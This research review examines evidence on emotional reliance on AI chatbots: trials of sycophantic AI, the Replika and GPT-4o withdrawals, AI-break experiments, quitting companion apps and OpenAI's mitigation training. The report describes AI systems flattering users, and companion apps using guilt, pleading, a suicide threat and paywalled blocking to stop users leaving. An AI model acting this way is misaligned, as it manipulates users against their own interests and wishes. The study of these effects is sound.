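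Neither survey can replace an experiment that changes how much people use AI and follows them for a year. A recent randomised trial of a two-week break changed use directly, but over a much shorter time. The long-term studies give reason to worry that chatbots worsen loneliness in some people, but they don't show how often this happens. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly describes the evidence as mixed and notes that effects seem to depend on the user, the design and the pattern of use.

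### Whether flattering AI makes friends less satisfying

An AI could also displace people without taking up much of anyone's time, by making human conversation seem worse. A friend may be tired, misunderstand, or suggest that a quarrel was partly your fault. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues tested this in five studies with 3,075 Americans (*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, 2026).

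One set of studies compared a sycophantic AI, which affirmed users' views and reasoning, with a neutral one that offered several perspectives and took no side. Both used the same underlying model and tone. In an initial study, people said they wanted understanding and validation much more from close friends and family than from AI. In the next, people who discussed a personal problem with the sycophantic AI got more understanding and validation than those who used the neutral one, and about the same amount of practical information.

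In the third study, 592 people each named a friend, partner or relative whom they would normally consult about a problem. They discussed the problem with one of the AIs and then predicted how a conversation with that person would go. Those who had talked to the sycophantic AI expected to need more effort to make themselves understood and were more likely to feel that they had already talked about the problem enough. Both effects were small, and people made these predictions after a single conversation, so the study doesn't show that talking to a friend actually became harder.

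The three-week trial provides stronger evidence about repeated use. Its 1,364 participants either had 12 sessions with a sycophantic AI, a neutral AI or one that challenged their views, or had no sessions. By the end, those who used the sycophantic AI were nearly as inclined to seek personal advice from it as from friends and family.

| After repeated use | Sycophantic compared with neutral AI |
|---|---|
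| Gap between turning to close people and turning to the AI (7-point scale) | 0.37 points smaller |
| Satisfaction with real-world social contact (7-point scale) | 5.51 against 5.70 |
| Time spent with other people | No significant difference |
| Feeling understood by other people | No significant difference |

Satisfaction fell by about a fifth of a standard deviation. A random person from the group with the sycophantic AI would be less satisfied than a random person from the other group about 56% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that even small effects could matter across hundreds of millions of users. That is true if the effect persists outside the trial, but nobody has measured whether it grows, levels off or disappears after three weeks.

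Because participants were randomly assigned to an AI, the difference is good evidence that sycophancy itself affects how people feel about their social lives. It is much less clear that AI use in general does. The neutral AI might have improved people's satisfaction while the sycophantic one left it unchanged. Comparing both with the group without AI can't easily settle this, because that group completed only the first and last surveys, while the others also answered weekly questions.

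The difference would probably be smaller in ordinary use, because the researchers chose topics in which the user was considering something unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so that uncritical agreement would matter. But the AI had no memory of past conversations, and a product with such memory might have a stronger effect.

In another study of 1,099 people by Ibrahim and colleagues, one conversation with the sycophantic AI did not make users blame the other person in a quarrel more. This counts against the simple explanation that the AI turned people against their friends by taking the user's side. The researchers' own explanation is that people felt almost as well understood by the AI as by those around them, which made their human relationships seem less special. The statistics are consistent with this, but it remains a hypothesis because the researchers did not separately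 vary how well understood people felt.

If so, people may have trouble noticing the problem, because they like the AI that causes it. In the fifth study, 500 people tried all three versions without knowing which was which, and 55% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. They chose it mainly because it seemed to understand them best and was easy to talk to.

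## Sudden loss of an AI companion: Replika and GPT-4o

People in the trials talked to an AI for a few weeks because researchers had asked them to, whereas many users of Replika and ChatGPT had chosen their AI themselves and had relied on it for months or years when the company changed or removed it. These events are the nearest thing to an unplanned withdrawal from AI, much like a pharmacy running out of a patient's sedative.

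Such events happen fairly often. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan et al., 2026) lists 30 on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026. In 20 cases the company did not adequately explain the change beforehand, and in 22 it offered no practical help, such as a way to save old conversations.

### Replika in February 2023

In February 2023, the company behind the companion app Replika removed its erotic role-play feature without notice, after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about risks to minors. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports that the change also affected adults outside Italy, some of whom took it as a romantic rejection. The loss was only partial, since they could still talk to their companion about anything else, but some felt that it was gone or had become "someone else".

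De Freitas and colleagues, who had earlier found that AI companions relieve loneliness, published a study of these reactions in September 2026. They compared the Replika change with OpenAI's switch from GPT-4o to GPT-5 in August 2025. They classified 54,861 posts from the 30 days before and after each change, all from Reddit forums about the two products.

| | Replika, 2023 | ChatGPT, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
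| Negative posts before the change | 13% | 20% |
| Negative posts after the change | 38% | 33% |
| Posts about losing an attachment that also mentioned mental health | About 20% | About 15% |

The last row covers only posts that expressed such a loss, so it doesn't mean that a fifth of Replika users were in crisis. Negative posts rose about twice as much on the Replika forum as on the ChatGPT forum, which fits Replika's focus on intimate relationships. But many people on the ChatGPT forum use the product for work and never had a companion, so the difference may be a poor measure of how attached users of each product reacted.

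The share of negative posts can also rise sharply even when most users feel no worse. Suppose a forum gets 100 posts a day, of which 13 are negative. After an update, the same people write the same posts, but 40 upset users who rarely post add one each. Now 53 of 140 posts, or 38%, are negative, which is the figure for Replika. Those 40 people may be truly distressed, but the percentage doesn't show whether they are one in ten users or one in ten thousand.

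De Freitas told Boles that people who post on Reddit are probably heavier users, and he expects them to react more strongly than the average person. He doesn't consider attachment to an AI a problem in itself, because it can give people a sense of security. He thinks the danger is that a company's decisions can then hurt them.

Do and colleagues used a more elaborate method to study 19 events. They collected 7.1 million posts and comments from 44 Reddit forums, from 90 days before each one to 14 days after it. They used software to detect signs of anxiety, stress, depression, loneliness, suicidal thoughts and grief. They also tracked forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa to allow for other events that affect everyone's mood.

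Expressions of anxiety, stress and suicidal thoughts increased immediately after a change, and grief-related language became more intense. Several of these effects were larger when the company removed something the relationship depended on or gave users no help with the transition.

The comparison forums can account for a bad week in the news, but not for upset users posting more. Do and colleagues included a change only if users lost access altogether or there was a documented negative reaction to it. Their average effect therefore describes changes that upset people, and the effect of a typical update would probably be smaller.

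### The closure of Soulmate AI

Users of the companion app Soulmate AI suffered a more complete loss, because the whole service shut down after about a week's notice. Jaime Banks collected written answers from 58 users around the time of the closure and published the results in 2024. According to Do and colleagues, users often described the loss as a death, literal or metaphorical, and tried to recreate their companion on another platform.

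Summarizing Banks's work, Lai (2026) explains in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* that how people coped depended partly on what they thought the companion was. People who saw it as a personality that could move tried to "reincarnate" it elsewhere, while those who thought it existed only inside the app grieved for something they could not get back.

A person who rebuilds their companion on another service hasn't really stopped using one. Similarly, some people in the Canadian benzodiazepine trial switched to another sedating drug. Researchers studying how people cope without an AI therefore need to ask whether participants have found another one. Banks questioned users directly, which gives a fuller picture than public posts, but we can't tell from 58 people how common each reaction was.

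### How OpenAI removed GPT-4o twice

*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, longer than any other since the original. Anyone who began using ChatGPT for comfort in that period probably got used to GPT-4o without choosing it.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 May 2024 | OpenAI releases GPT-4o |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 replaces it, with no transition period |
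| Within days | OpenAI restores GPT-4o for paying users |
| 29 January 2026 | OpenAI announces that it will retire GPT-4o |
| 13 February 2026 | GPT-4o disappears from ChatGPT |

OpenAI had promoted GPT-5 for months but did not warn users that they would lose the older models. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes complaints from people who had lost a working method they relied on professionally and from others who missed a model's personality. One Reddit user, whose post got 10,000 upvotes, wrote that GPT-4o had helped with anxiety, depression and "some of the darkest periods of my life".

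Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded that people seemed more attached to particular AI models than to earlier kinds of technology. He said OpenAI had made a mistake by suddenly withdrawing models that users depended on in their work. The company brought GPT-4o back for subscribers, but Altman said in a post quoted in Al Jazeera's *Women with AI ‘boyfriends’ mourn lost love after ‘cold’ ChatGPT upgrade* that it would "watch usage" while deciding how long to offer older models.

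Even subscribers did not regain full access to GPT-4o. In late September 2025, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another model during sensitive or emotional conversations, whichever model the user had selected. A subscriber who chose GPT-4o for comfort might therefore have lost it in the conversations where it mattered most to them.

OpenAI (2026) said in its January notice that it had restored GPT-4o because some subscribers needed more time to move tasks such as creative work, and because they preferred its warmth. It considered the newer models ready to take over because they had improved personalities and let users adjust ChatGPT's warmth and enthusiasm. Software developers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface. Wu reports that the version closest to ChatGPT's was removed from that interface on 17 February, leaving one from November 2024.

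### Why 0.1% understates attachment

OpenAI also justified the retirement by saying that "only 0.1% of users" still chose GPT-4o each day, but it did not say which users it had counted. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in August 2025, and 0.1% of that would be 700,000 people. If OpenAI counted only subscribers, the number would be much smaller.

If the 0.1% figure covers all users, most of them could not have chosen GPT-4o, because only paying users had had access since August. If one user in 20 paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the choice. A free user who had confided in GPT-4o every night until August would count as not choosing it, even if she missed it.

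A daily count also misses people who turn to the model only on bad days and people who left ChatGPT after the first removal. It probably includes some people who kept GPT-4o for writing or out of habit, but most of these problems make attachment look rarer than it was. The official estimate of benzodiazepine dependence was far too low for similar reasons.

The 0.1% figure supports a reasonable argument about the cost of running an old model for a small group, but it doesn't show how many people had relied on GPT-4o emotionally or how hard it was for them to lose it.

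### What people wrote about losing GPT-4o

Many protest posts on the social network X used the hashtag #keep4o. Wu analysed eight months of posts with this hashtag, and Lai analysed those from the first nine days. *The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) compared Japanese and English posts from the first 48 hours, most of them also from X.

| Study | Sample | Who classified the posts | Posts expressing attachment |
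|---|---|---|---|
| Wu | 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts, in 38 languages | GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the model in question | 15% of the posts that were clear enough to interpret |
| Lai | 1,482 English posts from 381 accounts | Two researchers | 27% |
| Naito | 74 Japanese and 76 English posts | One researcher, checked against a version of GPT-5 | 78% in Japanese, 38% in English |

These percentages are hard to compare because the studies counted different things. Wu counted only posts that gave trust, emotional support or a relationship as a reason to keep the model. Most posts gave no reason. Among those that did, 37% gave this reason, ahead of GPT-4o's style (31%), users' rights (29%) and the lack of an equal replacement (28%). A post could give two reasons.

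Much of the protest was about how OpenAI had behaved. Of the posts that made a demand, 46% called on the company to explain or take responsibility for its decisions, and 42% asked for access to GPT-4o. Only about 2% of interpretable posts were mainly about alternatives to the model. Wu's results are provisional because the classification has so far been checked on 200 posts, and only for the reasons people gave. On attachment, a human coder agreed moderately well with the majority of five AI models (a kappa of 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce).

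Lai's study is much smaller, but two people read and coded every post. About 27% of posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. Some posts did both. One user had named the companion Rui and wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." For this user, a newer model with the same name would not have replaced the companion.

Lai also tested whether the loss of choice made people protest differently. Among posts that mentioned this loss, 28% used the language of rights and consent, compared with 15% of other posts. They were not significantly more likely to use the language of grief or friendship, which suggests that anger about a forced change and sadness about a lost companion were at least partly separate reactions. However, Lai measured both with lists of phrases, which miss many posts that express the same idea in other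 words.

Naito attributes the large gap between Japanese and English posts to culture, arguing that Japanese users tend to describe a loss as a broken relationship while English speakers turn more to protest and humour. That may be true, but the study can't separate culture from differences in who posts about AI on X in each language. Naito also put ambiguous posts in the more emotional category, which may partly explain why attachment was more common in the study's English sample than in Lai's from the same week.

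Reddit users reacted similarly. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) found that in the week after GPT-5's release, users of the main ChatGPT forum wrote 1,332 posts complaining about the new model, the removal of GPT-4o or missing conversations. At least 30.5% of these posts involved emotional engagement with the AI, while such engagement makes up only about 1.8% of ChatGPT use overall. The two figures measure different things, but people who used ChatGPT emotionally were far more prominent among those complaining than among users in general.

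The change also seems to have disrupted ordinary conversation on a forum for people with AI companions. *Large Language Lovers* (2026) found that posts about model changes jumped immediately after GPT-5 appeared and then kept increasing. It also found a large drop in posts that shared pictures, songs and other creative work. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) reported that members of another such forum described grief that resembled bereavement and worried that a companion's personality might drift even when the model had officially stayed the same.

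All of these studies select for people who protested. The 381 accounts in Lai's sample averaged about four posts each, and the 6,270 in Wu's averaged about ten. Someone who was glad to get GPT-5, or only briefly sad to lose GPT-4o, had little reason to use the hashtag. Others may have been too ashamed of their attachment to write about it publicly. The posts show that some people were deeply upset, but not what share of GPT-4o's users they were.

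### Whether the distress was withdrawal

People who wrote angry or despairing posts in August 2025 could have been reacting to different losses. A novelist might have lost a tool she had spent months learning to use. A subscriber might have been furious that a product he paid for had disappeared overnight. Another user might have been grieving for a particular companion. Someone whose loneliness had eased while he talked to GPT-4o might have become lonely again, which is closer to relapse than to withdrawal.

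The clearest sign of withdrawal would be someone becoming lonelier or more anxious than they were before using the AI, then gradually recovering without it. Public posts can't show this because they include no measurements from before the person started using the AI, and the researchers did not follow individuals afterwards. De Freitas and colleagues stopped after 30 days, and Do and colleagues after 14.

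GPT-4o's return doesn't settle the question either. Quick relief after restarting an antidepressant is a useful clue, but the novelist, the angry subscriber and the grieving user would all have felt better as soon as GPT-4o came back. It would be more useful to compare subscribers, who regained access, with free users, who did not, but these studies of posts did not separate the two groups. Even if they had, people who paid to get GPT-4o back were probably more attached to it from the start.

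Another approach is to ask whether the replacement provided the same comfort. A patient who switches to an equivalent dose of a similar sedative should have little withdrawal, because the new drug acts on the same receptors. If GPT-5 was just as comforting, people who needed comfort in general should have adjusted fairly easily, while those attached to GPT-4o in particular should still have grieved.

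Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested the common complaint that newer models had lost their empathy. They ran 14 scripted conversations on topics such as grief, panic attacks and loneliness, five times with each of three models (GPT-4o and two newer ones), and had an AI score the 2,100 replies.

| Average score out of 10 | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
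| Empathy | 8.7 | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.4 | 8.9 | 9.2 |
| Avoiding harmful or unqualified advice | 9.7 | 9.4 | 9.3 |

Empathy did not differ significantly between the models. The newer models were better at noticing when someone was in danger, but gave riskier advice. Keeman and Keeman conclude that users mistook this change for a loss of empathy.

That conclusion is too strong. GPT-5-mini is smaller than the main GPT-5 model that replaced GPT-4o for most users, and the researchers had instructed every model to be warm. The empathy scores were also too close to the maximum to show much difference. An AI judge that can rate whether a reply acknowledges someone's feelings still can't tell whether it sounds like the companion that person has talked to for a year. The result is at least consistent with grief for a particular personality, which an equally kind replacement would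 not end.

Some of the distress may still have been withdrawal in the sense this report uses for AI. Users said GPT-4o calmed them or kept them going, so at least some of them probably became more anxious without it. But there is no good estimate of how many did or for how long.

### What two weeks' notice changed

In the first removal, in August, everyone lost GPT-4o without warning, but subscribers had it back within days. By the second, in February, only paying users still had it. They had 15 days' notice, and the loss was permanent.

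Wu found that #keep4o posts peaked in August and reached a higher peak around the retirement in February, despite the advance notice. Posting then stayed high for some time. By February the protesters were organised and had already seen OpenAI reverse a removal under pressure. The people who still had GPT-4o were also probably more attached to it than the average user in August. The higher peak therefore does not show that the second loss hurt more or that the notice was useless.

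Posting began to rise soon after the announcement, while subscribers still had GPT-4o. Their distress then could be fear, anger or grief in advance, but not withdrawal, because nobody had yet stopped using the model. The late rise in sadness in the British trial may have had a similar cause. Studies that measure distress only around the date of a removal can easily confuse distress about losing an AI with distress from being without it.

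There is some evidence that a warning makes the loss easier. Do and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people felt less loss if they knew beforehand that an immersive AI interaction would end, especially if they were strongly attached. A sense of control may also help. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) studied several communities of companion users and found more closure among those who ended the relationship themselves. People who thought a change could be reversed tended to get stuck trying to fix it. If that is right, GPT-4o's return in August may have made the loss in February harder for some users, by giving them hope that it would return again.

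But subscribers had no taper during the two weeks' notice, since they kept full access until 13 February and then had none. This is like a doctor telling a patient that the tablets will end in two weeks and prescribing the full dose until then. The patient has time to prepare, but without a period on lower doses, the patient's body cannot adjust gradually.

OpenAI could have tapered access to GPT-4o, for example by allowing fewer messages each week while users got to know its successor. Some subscribers may have tapered their own use by switching to the newer model on more and more evenings. The model switching that began in September, one of OpenAI's attempts to make emotional conversations safer, also reduced contact with GPT-4o. But users couldn't set its pace, so it was more like an imposed dose cut than a taper agreed with a doctor.

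Nobody knows whether a gradual reduction would have been kinder. The mental health crises that followed rapid opioid dose cuts are a reason to be careful with sudden removals, although those patients were also physically dependent, which AI users are not. Someone grieving for a companion might even prefer a clear ending, with time to save old conversations and say goodbye, to weeks of dwindling access.

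## Planned breaks from AI and accounts of quitting

Users had no say when Replika and ChatGPT changed, and nobody had measured how they felt beforehand. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids both problems and is the nearest AI counterpart to a discontinuation trial. The Stanford-led team paid 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States to give up AI assistants for either one day or 14 days, assigned at random.

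The comparison group stopped using AI for a day, rather than carrying on as usual, so that everyone had agreed to the same kind of task. The researchers hoped this would prevent uneven dropout between the groups and keep people from giving the answers they thought the team wanted. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked each person's ChatGPT account for new messages. Participants answered surveys before, during and at the end of the two weeks, and again two weeks later, when they were free to use AI as they liked.

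### Less loneliness and more company

The table compares the two-week group with the one-day group. Differences are in standard deviations.

| Outcome | During the break | Two weeks after it |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | −0.16 |
| Emotional state | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| In-person contact | +0.18 | Not measured |
| Social support | +0.10 | Not measured |
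| Satisfaction with social contact | +0.14 (could be chance) | Not measured |
| Feeling competent | No significant difference | +0.18 |

On average, these people felt slightly less lonely without AI. If they had come to need it for company, they should have felt lonelier, as in withdrawal. The effect is small, and someone picked at random from the two-week group would be less lonely than someone from the one-day group only about 53% of the time.

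The most likely explanation is that time with people replaced time with chatbots. In daily reports, the two-week group met more people than the comparison group, and the gap widened as the break went on. Some participants wrote that they had asked relatives for recipes or tried out ideas on colleagues instead of asking a chatbot, though only 7.7% of written answers mentioned this kind of swap. About 42% reported an improvement in their social lives, another 42% little or no change, and 9% a worse or mixed experience. Time spent working did not change significantly.

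The follow-up result suggests that loneliness had not gone back up once AI was available again. The larger figure doesn't mean that the benefit grew, because only 442 people answered that survey and the researchers analysed it with a different statistical model. People in the two-week group said they were still using AI less than the comparison group, but the ChatGPT records that 326 participants shared showed no significant difference. The two-week group may have kept up some of their new contact with people, whether or not they were still using AI less.

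Loneliness fell more in people with older ChatGPT accounts. Minutes of daily use, which participants estimated themselves, made no difference. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes part of people's routines over time, so a break changes more. That would fit the drug evidence, in which long use often seems to matter, but people who signed up earlier may also differ in their jobs or habits.

Expectation is harder to rule out here than in the heartburn trials, because everyone knew when they had stopped using AI, while the heartburn volunteers didn't know when the drug had stopped. Someone who has agreed to go two weeks without AI may decide to see more of their friends, or may simply be inclined to report that the break helped. One day without AI is unlikely to create the same expectation.

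### Why the trial says little about emotional reliance

Few of these people used ChatGPT for comfort. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84% of them, and a fifth had never used AI socially. Relationships and personal reflection made up 3.2% of the topics in the conversations the researchers collected.

The trial probably also excluded the people most likely to suffer, because participants had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week. Someone who has talked to ChatGPT every night since her divorce might well refuse, and the trial would then have no data on how she would have coped.

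Unusually, more people dropped out of the group with the shorter break. By the end of the two weeks, 26% of the one-day comparison group had left, compared with 14% of the two-week group. Money may explain this, since completing the break earned $80 in the two-week group and $5.71 in the one-day group. If the comparison group lost its busier and more sociable members, those who remained would be lonelier on average, and the two-week break would look more helpful than it was. The researchers reweighted the data to allow for dropout and got similar results, but reweighting can correct only for differences that the surveys recorded.

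About 81% of people in the two-week group who finished the study kept to the break. The other 49 sent a ChatGPT message or admitted using AI. The main analysis rightly kept them in their assigned group, but someone who gave in on the third day provides no evidence about what the tenth day without AI is like. Some breaches will also have gone unnoticed, because the researchers could see activity only on ChatGPT and relied on self-reports for other AI tools.

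The average can also change little even if a minority becomes very distressed. If one person in 20 had become a full standard deviation more miserable during the break and everyone else had felt the same, that would be about 15 people in the two-week group, but the group's average mood would have fallen by only 0.05 standard deviations. The researchers had planned the trial to detect differences of 0.3. The result is therefore reassuring for a typical office worker who uses ChatGPT for emails, but it provides almost no evidence about whether a small minority suffered.

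### Four days without AI at work

In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, a much smaller study, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked ten frequent users in South Korea, six of them students, to avoid AI for four working days. The participants wrote a diary entry whenever they felt the urge to use it.

Participants were uncomfortable and frustrated without AI. They put off tasks, accepted lower standards in their writing and misjudged how long things would take. One compared the experience to living without a dishwasher. That is the ordinary inconvenience of losing a good tool, and someone who had never adapted to AI would feel some of it too. A developer who said he could no longer even catch a bug described something closer to dependence, since he seemed to have lost a skill he would need to work alone.

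The diaries add some detail to the displacement explanation. Participants had come to see asking for help as a burden on other people, and one feared being called a "finger princess" or "finger prince", Korean slang for someone who asks questions they could easily look up. When the break forced them to ask, some found people more helpful than the AI. With ten participants and no comparison group, the diaries only illustrate the explanation. Oh and colleagues also selected people who depended on AI for practical tasks and deliberately excluded emotional dependence.

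### People who try to quit companion apps

Most evidence about emotionally attached users who try to stop comes from Reddit. *"Death" of a Chatbot* reproduces a post by a married man who role-played a prince with a devoted female knight. He uninstalled the app because it was taking up more and more of his time and thoughts, and afterwards wrote, "Now I feel empty".

Teenagers describe a similar emptiness, and many go back to the app. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues, 2026) analysed 318 posts about Character.AI by users who appeared to be 13 to 17. Some resolved to quit and deleted the app, then reinstalled it whenever they felt low. Like a patient who restarts a sedative after one bad weekend, they never learn whether the low mood came from withdrawal or from the loneliness that first led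 them to the app.

How common this is depends heavily on who collected the posts and how.

| Study | Posts or entries | Share describing a return to use |
|---|---|---|
| Namvarpour and colleagues | 318 posts by teenagers about Character.AI | 5% |
| Shen and colleagues | 197 entries that reported symptoms of addiction, ages unknown | 23% |

The second row comes from *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which drew on 14 Reddit forums, some of them for people with addictions. Neither percentage estimates how many users relapse. Namvarpour and colleagues found their posts by searching for words such as "addict", "quit" and "craving". A user who got bored with Character.AI and deleted it would have had little reason to use those words, or to post at all.

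The same problem is worse in Zhu, Coifman and Jin's *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026), because one of their two sources was the forum r/ChatbotAddiction. They acknowledge that people who leave quietly are probably missing from their data. They also note that posters often have other mental health problems or addictions, so the chatbot may be the cause of the distress, a way of coping with it, or both.

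Reports of failed attempts to cut down also appear outside Reddit. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, a 2026 review, cites a survey of undergraduates in Zimbabwe in which 65.8% reported such attempts. But the harms in that survey were mostly academic, so the figure may have little to do with using AI for comfort or company.

Some interviewees quietly stopped using chatbots or used them less. *Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026) describes a person who used a therapeutic chatbot daily for six months to make sense of social situations, then found that they no longer needed it. Others kept a companion but checked on it only now and then. About a quarter of the Character.AI users whom Zhang and colleagues traced after a year had also stopped.

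### What seems to help people stop

Simply trying to use the chatbot less, or not at all, had mixed results. Shen and colleagues found 79 entries in which people rated a way of quitting. The most common approach was breaking the habit, usually by deleting the app or account, which people rated helpful in 13 entries and unhelpful in 15.

Replacing the chatbot with something similar worked better. In 18 of 19 entries about hobbies or other creative outlets, such as writing stories or drawing, people absorbed in role-play called them helpful. Spending more time with people helped all four users who had treated the chatbot as a companion, but none of the three who had used it for role-play. These numbers are tiny, and people whose new hobby didn't help may not have reported it. Still, the pattern makes sense, because lonely people and people who love inventing stories lose different things when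 they delete the app.

Some teenagers stopped without planning much. In 18 of the posts that Namvarpour and colleagues studied, use fell after the writer made friends, started a relationship or became busy with other things. In another 17, the writer had lost interest because new content filters made the characters dull. A few unhappy users tried similar apps instead, so making an app worse doesn't always end the habit.

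The evidence that people find more closure when they choose to leave is weaker than it first appears. In its table of common patterns, *"Death" of a Chatbot* lists repeated attempts to repair or restore the companion as the usual response to endings that users chose, as it does for most endings imposed on them.

### Companions that discourage users from leaving

Unlike a medication, some companion apps do something close to objecting when a person stops using them. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 young adults from seven countries who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI. Thirteen also shared extracts from their conversations. Six of the relationships had ended.

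One woman decided to delete Replika after her exams because she no longer needed its support. Her companion's farewell was so emotional that she began to doubt the decision. Another tried to break up with a possessive character on Character.AI, which replied that it would kill itself if she left. She knew it wasn't real, but the reply left her afraid to try an AI relationship again. A third participant's companion would block her after arguments, and she used up her free messages trying to win it back, then had to pay for more.

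Chen and Hiniker conclude that these products are designed to hold on to their users. The paywall fits that conclusion. The suicide threat is less clear evidence, because another user had created the character, based on a mentally ill man in a book, and the model may have been playing the part. The study can't show how often any of this happens, because it included only sixteen people, some of whom had already posted about their experiences.

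*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) measured how companion apps respond when users say goodbye. GPT-4o played the user in short conversations with six popular apps and said goodbye after four exchanges, 200 times per app. Across five of the apps, 37% of the replies used guilt, curiosity or pressure to discourage the user from leaving. The rate ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on well-being, never did this.

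In the real chat data that the researchers checked, people said goodbye in only 12 to 23% of conversations, depending on the service. If users of the five apps say goodbye about as often, roughly 4 to 9% of their conversations would include a manipulative reply to a goodbye. But goodbyes were much more common in long conversations, so the people most involved with a companion probably get these replies most often.

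The researchers tested whether the replies work by having 1,161 American adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Each person got one of six replies to the goodbye and could leave at any point.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average time before leaving | Further messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary, friendly goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| A hint that it had one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
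| Grabbing the user's arm and refusing to let go | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Complaining that the user hadn't answered | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Surprise that the user was leaving so soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Pleading that it existed only for the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

Every manipulative reply kept people talking longer, but not because they enjoyed it. Curiosity explained the effect of the hint, and irritation explained some of the extra messages after the other replies. Many people stayed out of politeness. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued, and in about three-quarters of them the person repeated that they wanted to go.

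The delays were short, at most about 80 seconds longer than after a friendly goodbye, and participants had used the companion for only 15 minutes. Leaving a chat is also a much smaller step than giving up a companion for good. In a later experiment, De Freitas and colleagues found that the same tactics made people more inclined to abandon the app, especially when the language was needy or coercive. These tactics might therefore drive away casual users while making it harder for attached users to leave, though nobody has tested this in long-term users.

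Some apps also discourage users from deleting their accounts. Shen and colleagues quote Character.AI's 2025 account-deletion message, which warned users that they would lose "the love that we shared". Flourish shows that these practices are avoidable. *CompanionSafe* (2026), a set of safety tests for companion chatbots, checks whether a model pressures users to stay against their wishes. In one of its sample conversations, a Gemini model playing a bartender lets a tired customer pay and walk home without arguing.

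### Whether it is easier to cut down gradually

No published trial appears to have tested gradually reducing AI use in people who rely on it emotionally. Participants in the Stanford-led trial stopped all at once, and the Reddit ratings grouped cutting down with stopping completely. It is therefore unknown whether tapering use of an AI companion would reduce distress or only spread it out.

There are plausible arguments for both tapering and quitting at once. A person who cuts down slowly still has the companion on the worst evenings, which is when the teenagers tended to reinstall the app, and has time to find other company. But they also have to end a conversation every time they use it, and some apps respond to many goodbyes with a plea to stay. Someone who talks to a companion every night and tapers over ten weeks might say goodbye 50 times, while someone who deletes the app does so once.

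A useful trial would recruit adults who want to cut down and expect to find it hard, then randomly assign them to stop on a set date, reduce their use week by week, or continue for the time being. Researchers would need to follow them for months and ask whether they had moved to another chatbot. Volunteers should not be hard to find, since people already ask on Reddit how to quit.

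## Company and legal measures to limit emotional reliance on AI

Most people who try to give up an AI companion do so without help, but companies and lawmakers have begun to change the products. OpenAI has trained ChatGPT to reply differently to users who seem too attached to it, and twelve American states have passed laws on companion chatbots. There is fairly good evidence that training changes a chatbot's replies, but much less that any of these measures makes people less reliant on AI.

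### OpenAI's estimate of attached users

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) treats emotional reliance as one of three mental health priorities, alongside psychosis or mania and suicide. OpenAI is concerned about people who seem exclusively attached to the model at the expense of their relationships, well-being or obligations. This definition is narrow enough that it might exclude a man who talks to ChatGPT every night and would be miserable without it, but still sees his friends and goes to work.

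OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of users in a given week and 0.03% of messages showed signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT. With about 700 million weekly users, 0.15% would be roughly a million people.

The estimate could be wrong in either direction. It misses people who rely on ChatGPT but whose messages that week don't show it. It may also include people who aren't attached, because detectors of rare problems produce many false alarms, as OpenAI acknowledges. Suppose 1,000 of a million users are attached, and a detector finds 900 of them but also wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others. It would flag about 1,900 people, more than half of them by mistake.

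Anthropic found that 2.9% of conversations with its chatbot, Claude, were emotional, and that companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5%. These figures don't measure how attached users are to Claude.

### Whether ChatGPT's replies improved

OpenAI worked with more than 170 clinicians and wrote detailed guides to good and bad replies, which it used to train the model. In its published example, a user prefers talking to AI over real people. ChatGPT answers warmly but says it is there "to add to the good things people give you, not replace them". It then asks what makes these conversations feel easier.

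OpenAI reported that after it updated GPT-5, replies that broke its guidelines on emotional reliance fell by about 80% in real conversations. On a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations, an automated grader found that 97% of the new model's replies followed the guidelines, compared with 50% for the previous version. It also reported that clinicians found 42% fewer undesirable replies from the new model than from GPT-4o.

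The clinicians' result is the least impressive but probably the most informative. OpenAI used the same guides to train the model and to track its performance, so a high score from the automated grader partly shows that the model learned the grader's criteria. Clinicians used their own judgement, though they agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time. They also compared the new model with a different earlier model, which may explain some of the difference between the results.

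None of these figures measures whether users became less reliant. A user could get a perfect reply every night for a year and remain just as attached. Similarly, checking that doctors follow a prescribing guideline doesn't show how many patients are still on the drug.

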